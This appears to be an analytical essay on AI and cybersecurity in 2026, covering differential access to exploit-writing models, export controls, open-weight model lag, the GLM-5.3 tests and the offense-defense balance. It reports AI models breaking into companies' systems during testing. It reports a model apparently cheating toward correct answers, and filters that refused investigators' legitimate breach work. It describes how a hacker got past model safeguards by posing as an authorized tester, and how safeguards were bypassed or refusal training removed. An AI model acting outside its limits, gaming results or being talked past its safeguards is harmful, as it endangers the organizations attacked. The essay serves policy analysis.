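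Other developers had similar accidents. CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) that Meta had confirmed such a case, and The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) that Google's model had entered three companies' systems. Even though the testers meant no harm, a company breached this way at first has to do the same work as after a criminal attack. It has to find the intruder, shut it out and check what it changed.

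## Whether giving defenders early access buys enough time

A model that helps both sides equally can still favor defenders if they get it first. Suppose it takes anyone ten days to find a certain flaw with the model, and the owner then needs 60 days to repair it and get the repair onto users' machines. If attackers get the model on the same day as the owner, they can exploit the flaw for 60 days. If they get it 90 days later, the flaw is gone before they find it. With a head start of L days and a repair time of R days, users are exposed for

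R − L days, or not at all if L is at least R.

Policy researchers call the deliberate use of such a head start "differential access." L can also be negative. If a developer's model refuses to help with security work and attackers have another model that doesn't, the attackers may find the flaw a month before the software's owner does, and the exposure grows from 60 days to 90.

### Choosing who gets a model

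If a model has modest security capabilities, its developer can promote access by releasing the model openly or helping small organizations adopt it. This reaches the most defenders and lets other companies build products on the model, but attackers get it too. With a riskier model, the developer can manage access by checking who its customers are, switching off some functions and monitoring how people use the rest. That takes staff and technology, and every extra check deters some legitimate users. For the riskiest models, the developer can deny access by default and make exceptions for a few well-protected defenders.

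The defenders who most need help are often the least able to use early access to a model. A small hospital probably has no one who can safely run a model that writes exploits. A developer could protect more patients by giving the model to the company that makes the hospital's software, because one fix reaches every customer. The strictest option is for a government to keep the model to itself, test other organizations' networks on request, and tell them what weaknesses it finds.

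### The programs of 2026

Anthropic started with tight limits on access. In April it gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organization had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

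Even 200 organizations is a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic expects to need the most advanced tools. If 200,000 need them, Glasswing reached one in a thousand. Anthropic said it would expand its Cyber Verification Program, which is meant to give many more organizations Mythos-class abilities for specific defensive tasks. It also sells Claude Security, which scans code with models available to any customer.

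In June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for the general release of a Mythos-class model. It then released its next models with different safeguards and access. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Mythos is a version of Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, and that only vetted organizations can use it.

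OpenAI has a similar program for defenders, called Daybreak. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that both companies require organizations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. In June, OpenAI made its security model GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive and more capable, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that it beat Claude Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. OpenAI also started Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits to improve open-source software. Maintainers may benefit from the project without qualifying for a restricted model.

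### Nineteen days of export control

On June 12, the US Commerce Department used export controls, rules that keep sensitive technology from foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both models returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order from the same month had called only for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. In October, "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" on the legal site Lawfare described the result as licensing in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, so outsiders can't check what a developer must do to avoid another withdrawal.

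According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the order restricted the two models to U.S. citizens. Nationality is a crude way to separate defenders from attackers. The restriction excludes foreign spies, but it also excludes defenders such as a German hospital and still gives American criminals access.

Within days of the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that people in any country could download. It was weaker than the withdrawn models. CAISI, the center at the US standards institute NIST that tests AI models, found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The order may therefore have kept stronger tools from some attackers for 19 days, but it also took them away from defenders during that time.

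### Telling a defender from an attacker

Developers check identities because they can seldom tell from a request for security work what the work is for. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a modestly skilled hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker presented the work as an authorized security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and the hacker got around all of them.

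Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that leading US models refused, because of their safeguards, to help Hugging Face investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download, used GLM-5.2 instead. The filters let the hacker's requests through but blocked similar ones from the investigators.

Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for a working exploit, and 990 of them are defenders. If the requests all look alike, a filter based only on the text has no good setting. Refusing every request turns away 990 defenders to stop ten attackers. Refusing 30% of them turns away about 297 defenders and stops about three attackers.

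An identity check gives the developer information that the text of a request doesn't. Suppose 900 of 990 defenders can prove where they work, and one of ten attackers gets through with a stolen account. The developer answers those 901 requests and refuses the other 99, which come from nine attackers and 90 defenders.

Those 90 are unlikely to be a random sample. A bank's security department can easily show a contract and a company address, but a volunteer, a student or a freelance researcher often can't. The developer also has to keep monitoring approved accounts, because a verified employee can misuse the model or lose a password.

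### How far behind open-weight models are

Defenders lose their head start when attackers get a comparable model that no company controls. In July 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones. In its internal tests of models from January to September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill. With five attempts per task, GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as the best closed models released four months before it. The higher figure comes from simulated networks. On The Last Ones, the 32-step attack described earlier, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI regards the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks.

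The range describes only the best open-weight model in each test. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks but more than seven months behind on The Last Ones. There it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model for cyber tasks.

Later estimates cover GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. CAISI put it about four months behind leading US systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry used Epoch AI's index to estimate a longer lag for the same model in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

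| Who measured | Open-weight model | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder | Several | Length of tasks completed | 5.7 months |
| CAISI, reported by AsiaOne | GLM-5.3 | Government tests | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, reported by Barry | GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |

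Much of the disagreement probably arises because the tests measure different skills. By Z.ai's own figures, which Baptista and Chen report, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws, and Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests exploit writing, GLM-5.3 trailed 54.4% to 78.0%. Mythos 5 also did better on a timed test of exploit writing, finishing 181 tasks in two hours to GLM-5.3's 105. After six hours, Mythos 5 had finished 247 (up 36%) and GLM-5.3 had finished 130 (up 24%). Epoch AI's index mostly measures exploit writing, where open-weight models are weakest, so one would expect it to show a longer lag.

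Long attacks also widen the gap, because small differences in reliability compound.

The estimated lag also depends on how researchers measure it. AISI finds a closed model with a score similar to the open-weight model's and counts the time between their releases, so the answer depends on when companies happened to release models. Any such lag measures only how long open-weight models took to match an earlier closed model. Suppose the best closed model scores 40 in February and 70 in April, and an open-weight model released in June scores 40. The lag in June is four months. Defenders preparing for the April model want to know when an open-weight model will score 70, which might happen in August or not until December. AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

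Open-weight developers also differ in how far they trail the leading models. According to NIST, a joint British and American test in July found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, performed significantly below the most recent leading models on cyber tasks. Open-weight models also seem to be closer to the leading models in general ability than in security. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average overall lag of four months in May. Sebastian Raschka calculated in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" that by December 3, the best open-weight model was about three months behind on general benchmarks.

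A lower price can make up for some of the lag. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, based on the developers' list prices. An attacker could therefore make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The lower price helps less when an attack includes a step that the cheaper model can never complete.

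### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. During that time, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. Z.ai then released it under the MIT license, which lets anyone use and modify it, and acknowledged that it could not control what people did with it. Axios reports that Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws by having it practice cyber tasks, so the skill was less surprising than the company's term "emergent" suggests.

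Two weeks is a short head start for repairing software. The Firefox fixes that Anthropic studied took a median of 19 days just to reach users after becoming public.

On September 17, CAISI published an assessment that called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far. Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own tests in Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, lists the main results:

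| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Full control of other open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | 6% |

The first row amounts to 12.2% against 13.7%. If the attempts were independent, the true difference could range from about six percentage points in favor of Mythos Preview to three in favor of GLM-5.3. Repeated attempts at the same flaw are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The test rules out a gap like the one in the spring, but it doesn't show that the two models are equal. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could use 21 of 41 flaws to run code of its choice, while no other model could do so with any of them in the standard setup.

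Anthropic also treats the second row as a sign that GLM-5.3 has crossed a threshold, because Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both scored zero. Four successes against none is weak evidence by itself, but other tests also suggest a jump in capability. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

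Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it gains if customers conclude that open-weight models are dangerous and that Claude is well protected. Anthropic also chose which techniques to test, and AISI's experts have broken the safeguards of every system covered by their 2025 report. But the finding about GLM-5.3 has independent support. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular gave the model 13 attack scenarios and it refused none of the tasks.

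The bypass rate matters less for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because people who have the weights can often reverse refusal training. Vonk puts the cost of doing this to GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. Even a perfect score in Anthropic's test would have delayed a determined attacker only briefly.

Irregular's results also show that GLM-5.3 still trailed the best closed models. It completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once, a record for an open-weight model in Irregular's tests. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different scenarios. When GLM-5.3 was tested on finding flaws planted in open-source code, code it remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. It may therefore do worse on private code it hasn't seen. Irregular has observed the same behavior in closed models, so it is unclear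 whether remembered code makes the lag look shorter or longer.

### What the head start was worth

Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights between four and five months after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. Less than three months later, GLM-5.3, which performed about as well in Anthropic's exploit tests, was free to download.

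Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks, and the firms in Mosk's study disclosed an estimated 1.4 to 2.2 times as many flaws as they would have without access. Whether four or five months was enough depends on R, the repair time. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single release, so the head start was long enough for it to find many flaws, repair them and distribute the fixes. Open-source maintainers were patching about 23 of the flaws in Anthropic's reports each week. At that rate they would repair about 460 in 20 weeks, but 4,458 reports still had no recorded patch in November. A medical scanner that gets an update every 180 days could remain exposed for 40 days after a 140-day head start ends.

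Each new model can renew the head start. If open-weight models stay five months behind, defenders with access can always search their code with tools that attackers will not have for another five months. But they have to repeat the search with each model and finish the repairs before the next wave of reports.

Most defenders were not in the program. Anthropic's terms exclude Chinese firms, and a small software company or an independent researcher had little chance of becoming one of 200 partners. Excluded defenders still benefit from repairs to products they use, such as a browser. Some open-source maintainers can also have their code scanned without using a restricted model, and Z.ai offers them scans too. These repairs and scans don't cover software that an excluded company has written for its own use. That company gets no head start, and it falls behind if attackers start using an open-weight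 model before it does.

Uren argues that open-weight models have made the debate about restricting Mythos moot. Uren says governments can't stop criminals from getting capable models, so they should prepare for everyone having one by securing government and private systems. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, adds that no single hard task holds back most cybercrime. A criminal who privately runs a team of moderately skilled agents could speed up every stage of an attack, so restricting the model that writes the best exploits would not address the larger danger.

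Both arguments are stronger for ordinary crime than for attacks that need new exploits. Uren's example involves two closed models with weak filters, so it is better evidence about filters than about open-weight models. Both commentators were also responding to models much worse than Mythos Preview at writing exploits. The restriction may have become largely moot in August, but it was not necessarily moot in April, when Firefox still contained hundreds of flaws that Mozilla has since fixed.

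Others doubt that the danger is so great. According to *GLM-5.3*, an article on the Donweb blog, the researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out on October 6 that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model, more than a month after its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. But a month is not long to plan, carry out and investigate an attack. Someone who runs a model on private computers also leaves no records with an AI company, and Anthropic used such records to discover the Chinese spying operation of 2025.

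Developers also have more control over a closed release than an open one after a mistake. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 within days and restored it less than three weeks later, whereas Z.ai cannot recall GLM-5.3, whatever investigators learn about its use.

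## Whether growing capability favors defenders in the long run

Restricting a model gives defenders a few months at most, as the release of GLM-5.3 showed. After that, both sides search the same software with tools of similar strength, and the tools keep improving. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) concluded that when both sides' capabilities grow equally, the growth helps attackers at first and defenders later.

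### Why equal growth can change sides

In their model, a program contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them, and the defender finds D and fixes them all. If neither search influences the other, the attacker is left on average with

A × (N − D)/N

usable flaws, where (N − D)/N is the share that the defender missed.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side independently finds any given flaw with probability x, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. On average, the attacker is left with 100x(1 − x) usable flaws. At x = 0.1, the attacker finds 10 flaws, the defender has fixed one of them, and 9 still work. At x = 0.5, the attacker finds 50 and 25 still work. At x = 0.9, the attacker finds 90, but the defender has fixed 81 of them, which again leaves 9.

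Weak searches rarely find the same flaws. In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued from this that looking for flaws hardly protects anyone, since attackers would probably never have found the ones that defenders fix. In the model, his argument holds when x is low. The attacker knows only one in ten of the flaws the defender fixes at x = 0.1, but nine in ten at x = 0.9.

The model assumes that every fix reaches users. If users never install 30% of the fixes, the defender closes only 63 flaws at x = 0.9, and the attacker knows 90% of the other 37, or about 33. The last column of the table also accounts for attackers' ability to learn about flaws from the published fixes.

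| x | All fixes installed | 30% not installed | 30% not installed, attackers study the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.3 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 32.5 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 33.3 | 36 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

If both sides find every flaw but 30% go unfixed, attackers can still exploit those, and the defender's long-run advantage almost disappears. For some software the unfixed share is much higher. By November, open-source maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

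Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in ground invasions. An army that can cover only half its border leaves the other half open to attack, but the gap closes once it has enough troops to cover the whole border. Defenders benefit from growth in the end only if they can cover everything, and in some conflicts they can't. In a standard model of missile defense, for example, each interceptor has a fixed chance of missing. If a ship fires two interceptors at each of ten missiles, and each interceptor hits 70% of the time, an average of 0.9 missiles get through. If both sides grow tenfold, to 100 missiles and 200 interceptors, an average of 9 get through, so equal growth helps only the attacker.

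Filtering out jailbreaks looks more like missile defense than like searching software for flaws, because nobody has a finite list of harmful prompts to work through. Theoretical limits on fast filters also suggest that some harmful prompts will always get past them. The case for defenders gaining the advantage in the long run therefore applies much more to software than to AI models.

### New code, shared discoveries and unequal budgets

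Real programs also gain new flaws. Suppose developers find and fix 90% of a program's flaws every year, but their new code adds 50. Eventually, the program has about 56 flaws before each year's search, and the developers miss five or six of them. If AI lets them write ten times as much code of the same quality, the number they miss rises to about 56. Garfinkel and Dafoe write that the picture "would seem to decisively favor defense" only if defenders find large majorities of their flaws and do so faster than new ones appear. In a Georgetown University study, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) points out that faster software development could give attackers more to attack.

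Shared discoveries help the defender. If r is the correlation between the two sides' finds, from 0 for unrelated searches to 1 for identical ones, the attacker is left with

100x(1 − x)(1 − r).

With r = 0.6, the worst case falls from 25 flaws to 10. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated tools might overlap more than people do in the flaws they find. Epoch AI's tests provide some evidence for this, since GLM 5.3 found the same unpublished Firefox flaw in every attempt. A defender who had run that model first would probably have found the flaw too. But finding the same flaw as an attacker only protects users if the fix reaches them before the attack.

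Unequal budgets can outweigh both effects. If there are 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender independently find each one with probabilities a and d, the attacker finds on average 100a(1 − d) flaws that the defender misses. That is 45 flaws when a = 0.9 and d = 0.5, and 5 when the budgets are reversed.

*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains why the cost of running AI could create such a gap. Ordinary security software costs almost nothing to run once written, so defenders can use it everywhere. The best AI models do better the longer they work, but longer runs cost more. If a thorough search costs $10,000 per program, a company with 1,000 programs has to spend $10 million to search them all, while an attacker can pick ten and spend $100,000.

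Falling prices and shared costs reduce this disadvantage. CNAS reported that the price of a given level of AI ability had fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, although the newest models remained expensive. Defenders can also share the cost of finding flaws. When Mozilla finds and fixes a flaw in Firefox, the update protects every user who installs it, whereas rival attackers seldom tell one another what they have found.

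### Whether the supply of flaws can run out

When Mozilla released its 271 Firefox fixes in April, it declared that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." Its argument resembles the right-hand side of the Garfinkel-Dafoe curve. As long as people can find flaws that machines can't, an attacker can spend months of expert work on a single flaw and be fairly sure that the defender hasn't found it. Once machines can find every flaw that people can, the defender can search the whole program with little effort, and the attacker no longer gains an advantage from those months of work.

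CNAS takes nearly the opposite view, describing the flaws in sufficiently complex software as "effectively inexhaustible" under current ways of building it, so better tools will keep finding more. Removing them all may even be computationally infeasible.

Mozilla is optimistic because Mythos Preview found no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and because Firefox has a modular design that people can understand. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because engineers who have read a report of a flaw may easily believe that an expert would have spotted it. Mozilla itself sees a threat to the second. If AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complicated for people to follow, and the number of flaws could grow as fast as the ability to find them.

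Firefox's later record doesn't yet show that its security flaws are running out. The October 27 release still contained 167 security fixes, six months after the big April release, and GLM 5.3 had just found a flaw that Mozilla's searches had missed. Stronger models may be working through the remaining flaws, or new code may be adding flaws as old ones are fixed. If the number of new flaws found fell steadily despite better models and equal effort, that would be good evidence for Mozilla's view.

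Schneier agreed with Mozilla in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), but only on the assumption that defenders can write patches and get them to users quickly. In the example above, attackers have 9 usable flaws if that assumption holds and 33 if it doesn't.

### One flaw against many steps

People often argue that attackers will always have the advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to protect everything. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), written by experts to inform US policymakers, repeats this argument. It is nearly true for some systems. Heartbleed, a flaw in software that many websites used, let attackers read other people's private data directly from the server, with few further defenses in the way.

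Most intrusions take several steps. An attacker may have to get past a firewall, install a program without alerting the antivirus software, find the valuable data and send it out unnoticed. Lohn lists both "attackers only need one success" and "attackers must penetrate all defenses" as arguments. These arguments are compatible because an attacker has to get through every layer in one campaign but can run many campaigns and needs only one to succeed.

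Suppose an intrusion has ten steps and the defender has a 20% chance of catching the intruder at each one. The chance of finishing unnoticed is 0.8^10, or about 11%. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 90%. Attempts are rarely independent, though. A failed attempt can reveal the attacker's methods and servers, which defenders can then block, and defenders often share what they learn.

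Speed may matter more than the number of attempts. If the risk of being caught depends on how long the intruder is in the network, working ten times as fast raises an AI agent's chance of finishing unnoticed from 11% to 80%. If the defender also detects intruders ten times as fast, the chance drops back to 11%. Defenders can also slow intruders down, for example by requiring a person to approve large file transfers or disk encryption, but this slows ordinary work too.

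Recent tests provide only partial evidence on whether growing capability favors defenders. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on the Zero Energy range show that the best models can now complete a long chain of attack steps, but nobody responded to the intrusions during the test. In an op-ed summarized in CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), Lohn warned that layered defenses could break down against attackers who adapt and work at large scale.

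The attacker's goal also matters. A criminal who wants a ransom from anyone can try 10,000 companies and move on from those that respond to the attack. A spy who wants one company's designs cannot switch to another target, and one who wants to stay in the network for a year has to avoid discovery the whole time or break in again after each discovery.

### What experts expect

The National Academies expect attackers to gain more in the near term because AI can speed up attacks more easily than defense. One agent can find a flaw, write an exploit and draft a deceptive email without asking anyone. Defenders have to check alerts, coordinate teams and install patches without interrupting services.

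In their 2025 review, *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues also expected attackers to benefit more in the short term. They found that AI was helping defenders detect attacks, but that few defenders used it to sort and repair flaws. Most AI attacks on software were then still research demonstrations, while the use of AI to deceive people was already widespread. The finding about software attacks is now dated, since Google has seen an agent write and launch exploits by itself, but the slow repair of flaws remains a problem.

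CNAS started from a more favorable view of the present. In September 2025 it judged that AI had so far helped defenders on balance, by letting them monitor large networks and respond quickly. Besides running costs, it named two developments that could reverse this:

- Fully automated attacks would remove the months of human preparation that sophisticated operations need. This preparation helps explain why cyberattacks played only a modest role in Russia's invasion of Ukraine.
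- Unreliable AI hurts careful users more. A criminal may not mind if an agent crashes half the computers it enters, but a hospital can't let a defensive agent do that.

Lohn doubts that there is a single answer to whether AI favors attackers or defenders. He examines nine arguments for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's, and lists 44 ways AI could affect them and the character of cyber conflict. AI's effect often depends on where it is used. Inside a company's network, the defender can run a large model on powerful machines, while an intruder must either use little computing power or risk discovery by sending data out. The defender has no such advantage when both sides search open-source code on their own computers.

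An analysis in Lawfare predicts that AI will change attacks least against large, well-defended targets, partly because big organizations have more data to train their defensive models on. It drew on evidence up to early 2025, before agents could complete the attacks they can now. Even if the prediction is right, it offers little reassurance for smaller or less well-defended targets.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) focuses on what it calls trailing-edge organizations, which rely on old software, have few security staff and install updates slowly. It cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication. The Garfinkel-Dafoe model assumes that defenders invest as attackers do. For a company that doesn't, d stays low, and every improvement in the attacker's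 tools gives the attacker more usable flaws.

Many such companies have escaped serious attacks because attacking them didn't pay. If an intrusion takes $5,000 worth of an expert's time and brings in $1,000 on average, nobody has a financial reason to try it. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the same company becomes a profitable target without having changed anything. Murphy and Stone expect many more attacks for this reason, and expect most victims to invest in security only afterwards.

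The National Academies think defenders may have an advantage in the long run because they have a better view of their own systems. An AI that knows every machine, program and setting in a network could continuously search for flaws, repair them and watch for intruders, and an outsider would struggle to match that knowledge. Paul England, one of the National Academies authors, calls the long-term outlook "cautiously optimistic" in Galvin (2026), *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, and says the main task is to shorten the dangerous period before then.

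However, defenders often don't use this potential advantage. The credit agency Equifax missed one old web application when it installed a critical patch in 2017, because it relied on employees to know which software ran where. Intruders got in through that application and took the records of about 148 million Americans. Lohn quotes a former head of the US National Security Agency's hacking team as saying that the team took the time to know a network better than the people who designed and secured it. AI could give companies a complete inventory of their systems, but they would still have to act on it.

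### Proving that a program is correct

All of this assumes that defenders have to find flaws before attackers do. Formal verification could prevent some flaws entirely. A developer writes a specification, which states precisely what the program must do, and then a mathematical proof that the program does it for every possible input. A small program called a proof checker verifies each step.

A specification for the program that sets aside memory for a 100-character name could require that no name ever makes the program write past the hundredth character. The proof has two cases. If the name has at most 100 characters, the program copies it and stays within the limit. If the name is longer, the program returns an error and copies nothing. These cases cover every possible name, so a cleverer attacker or a more powerful model can't find one that breaks the rule.

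If a repair comes with a proof, a computer can check it as mechanically as it checks an exploit. The developer has to trust only the checker and the specification, not the AI that wrote the proof. A quick, reliable check also makes it possible to train models to write better proofs.

In terms of the Garfinkel-Dafoe model, a security proof reduces N, the number of flaws, so it works however well the attacker searches. Lohn notes that even superhuman attackers would have fewer ways in if more systems were provably secure.

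Verified software is already used in cryptography, operating system kernels and compilers (*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, 2026). It is still rare because proofs take experts a lot of time. AI has begun to change that. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan and Kan (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 to prove statements in Coq, a widely used proof system. The model proved all 318 statements in one project, reglang, without help from a Coq expert. Earlier AI provers had proved only about one in eight.

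In that test, the model received the statements it had to prove. Writing a program and its proofs together is harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 43 projects adapted from real software, with 743 functions and 2,705 specifications in total. The agents had to write every function and prove every specification, because even one unproved specification could hide a flaw. Earlier benchmarks mostly covered single functions or supplied the finished code.

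The best of four model configurations completed 27 of the 43 projects, or 63%. Ten projects were too hard for all four, even when the agents received working code and only had to write the proofs. The agents struggled most with properties that depend on several parts of a program. They tended to prove each specification separately instead of building general results they could reuse. Changing one function also sometimes broke proofs elsewhere.

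It also helped that agents were free to write the code, because they could replace a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specification and was easier to prove correct. A company would still have to check that the simpler version is fast enough, unless the specification covers speed.

### What a proof doesn't cover

A proof only guarantees what the specification states. One specification in *Vero* concerns a bank. Slightly simplified, it requires that for every account and ledger,

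if the account doesn't exist yet, its balance after the program creates it is zero.

A program that erased all the other accounts while creating the new one would satisfy this rule. To protect the other balances, the developer has to think of another rule and add it.

Specifications can also be wrong. Ye and colleagues reviewed theirs by hand and also let agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to meet or that the reference code was incorrect. This exposed several errors that the reviewers had missed. Such proofs can catch contradictions, but not a specification that is too weak. If AI also writes the specifications, someone still has to decide whether they describe what users need.

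Verified code usually runs alongside unverified code. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026), AI agents started from a description in ordinary language and produced a program, its specification and a proof, but the proof covered only the core of the project. The finished interpreter, a program that carries out instructions, passed all 265 test cases, which covered all 47 of its instructions, but tests give weaker assurance than a proof. An attacker who can't break the core can look for a flaw in the code around it, or trick an employee into revealing a password.

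Old software is the largest obstacle. Firefox contains decades of C++ code, a language in which memory errors are common, and Mozilla says it can't stop all other work to rewrite that code. Even Rust, a safer language that Mozilla uses for some newer parts, prevents only certain types of flaw. A complete proof of correctness would also require working out what each old component is supposed to do, including undocumented behavior that websites now rely on.

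Murphy and Stone think it is realistic for some well-equipped companies to verify all software, but not for most. Smaller companies can still benefit when a supplier verifies a product they use, but they have to install the new version. A company with the problems Equifax had in 2017 would first have to find out which of its machines still run the old version.
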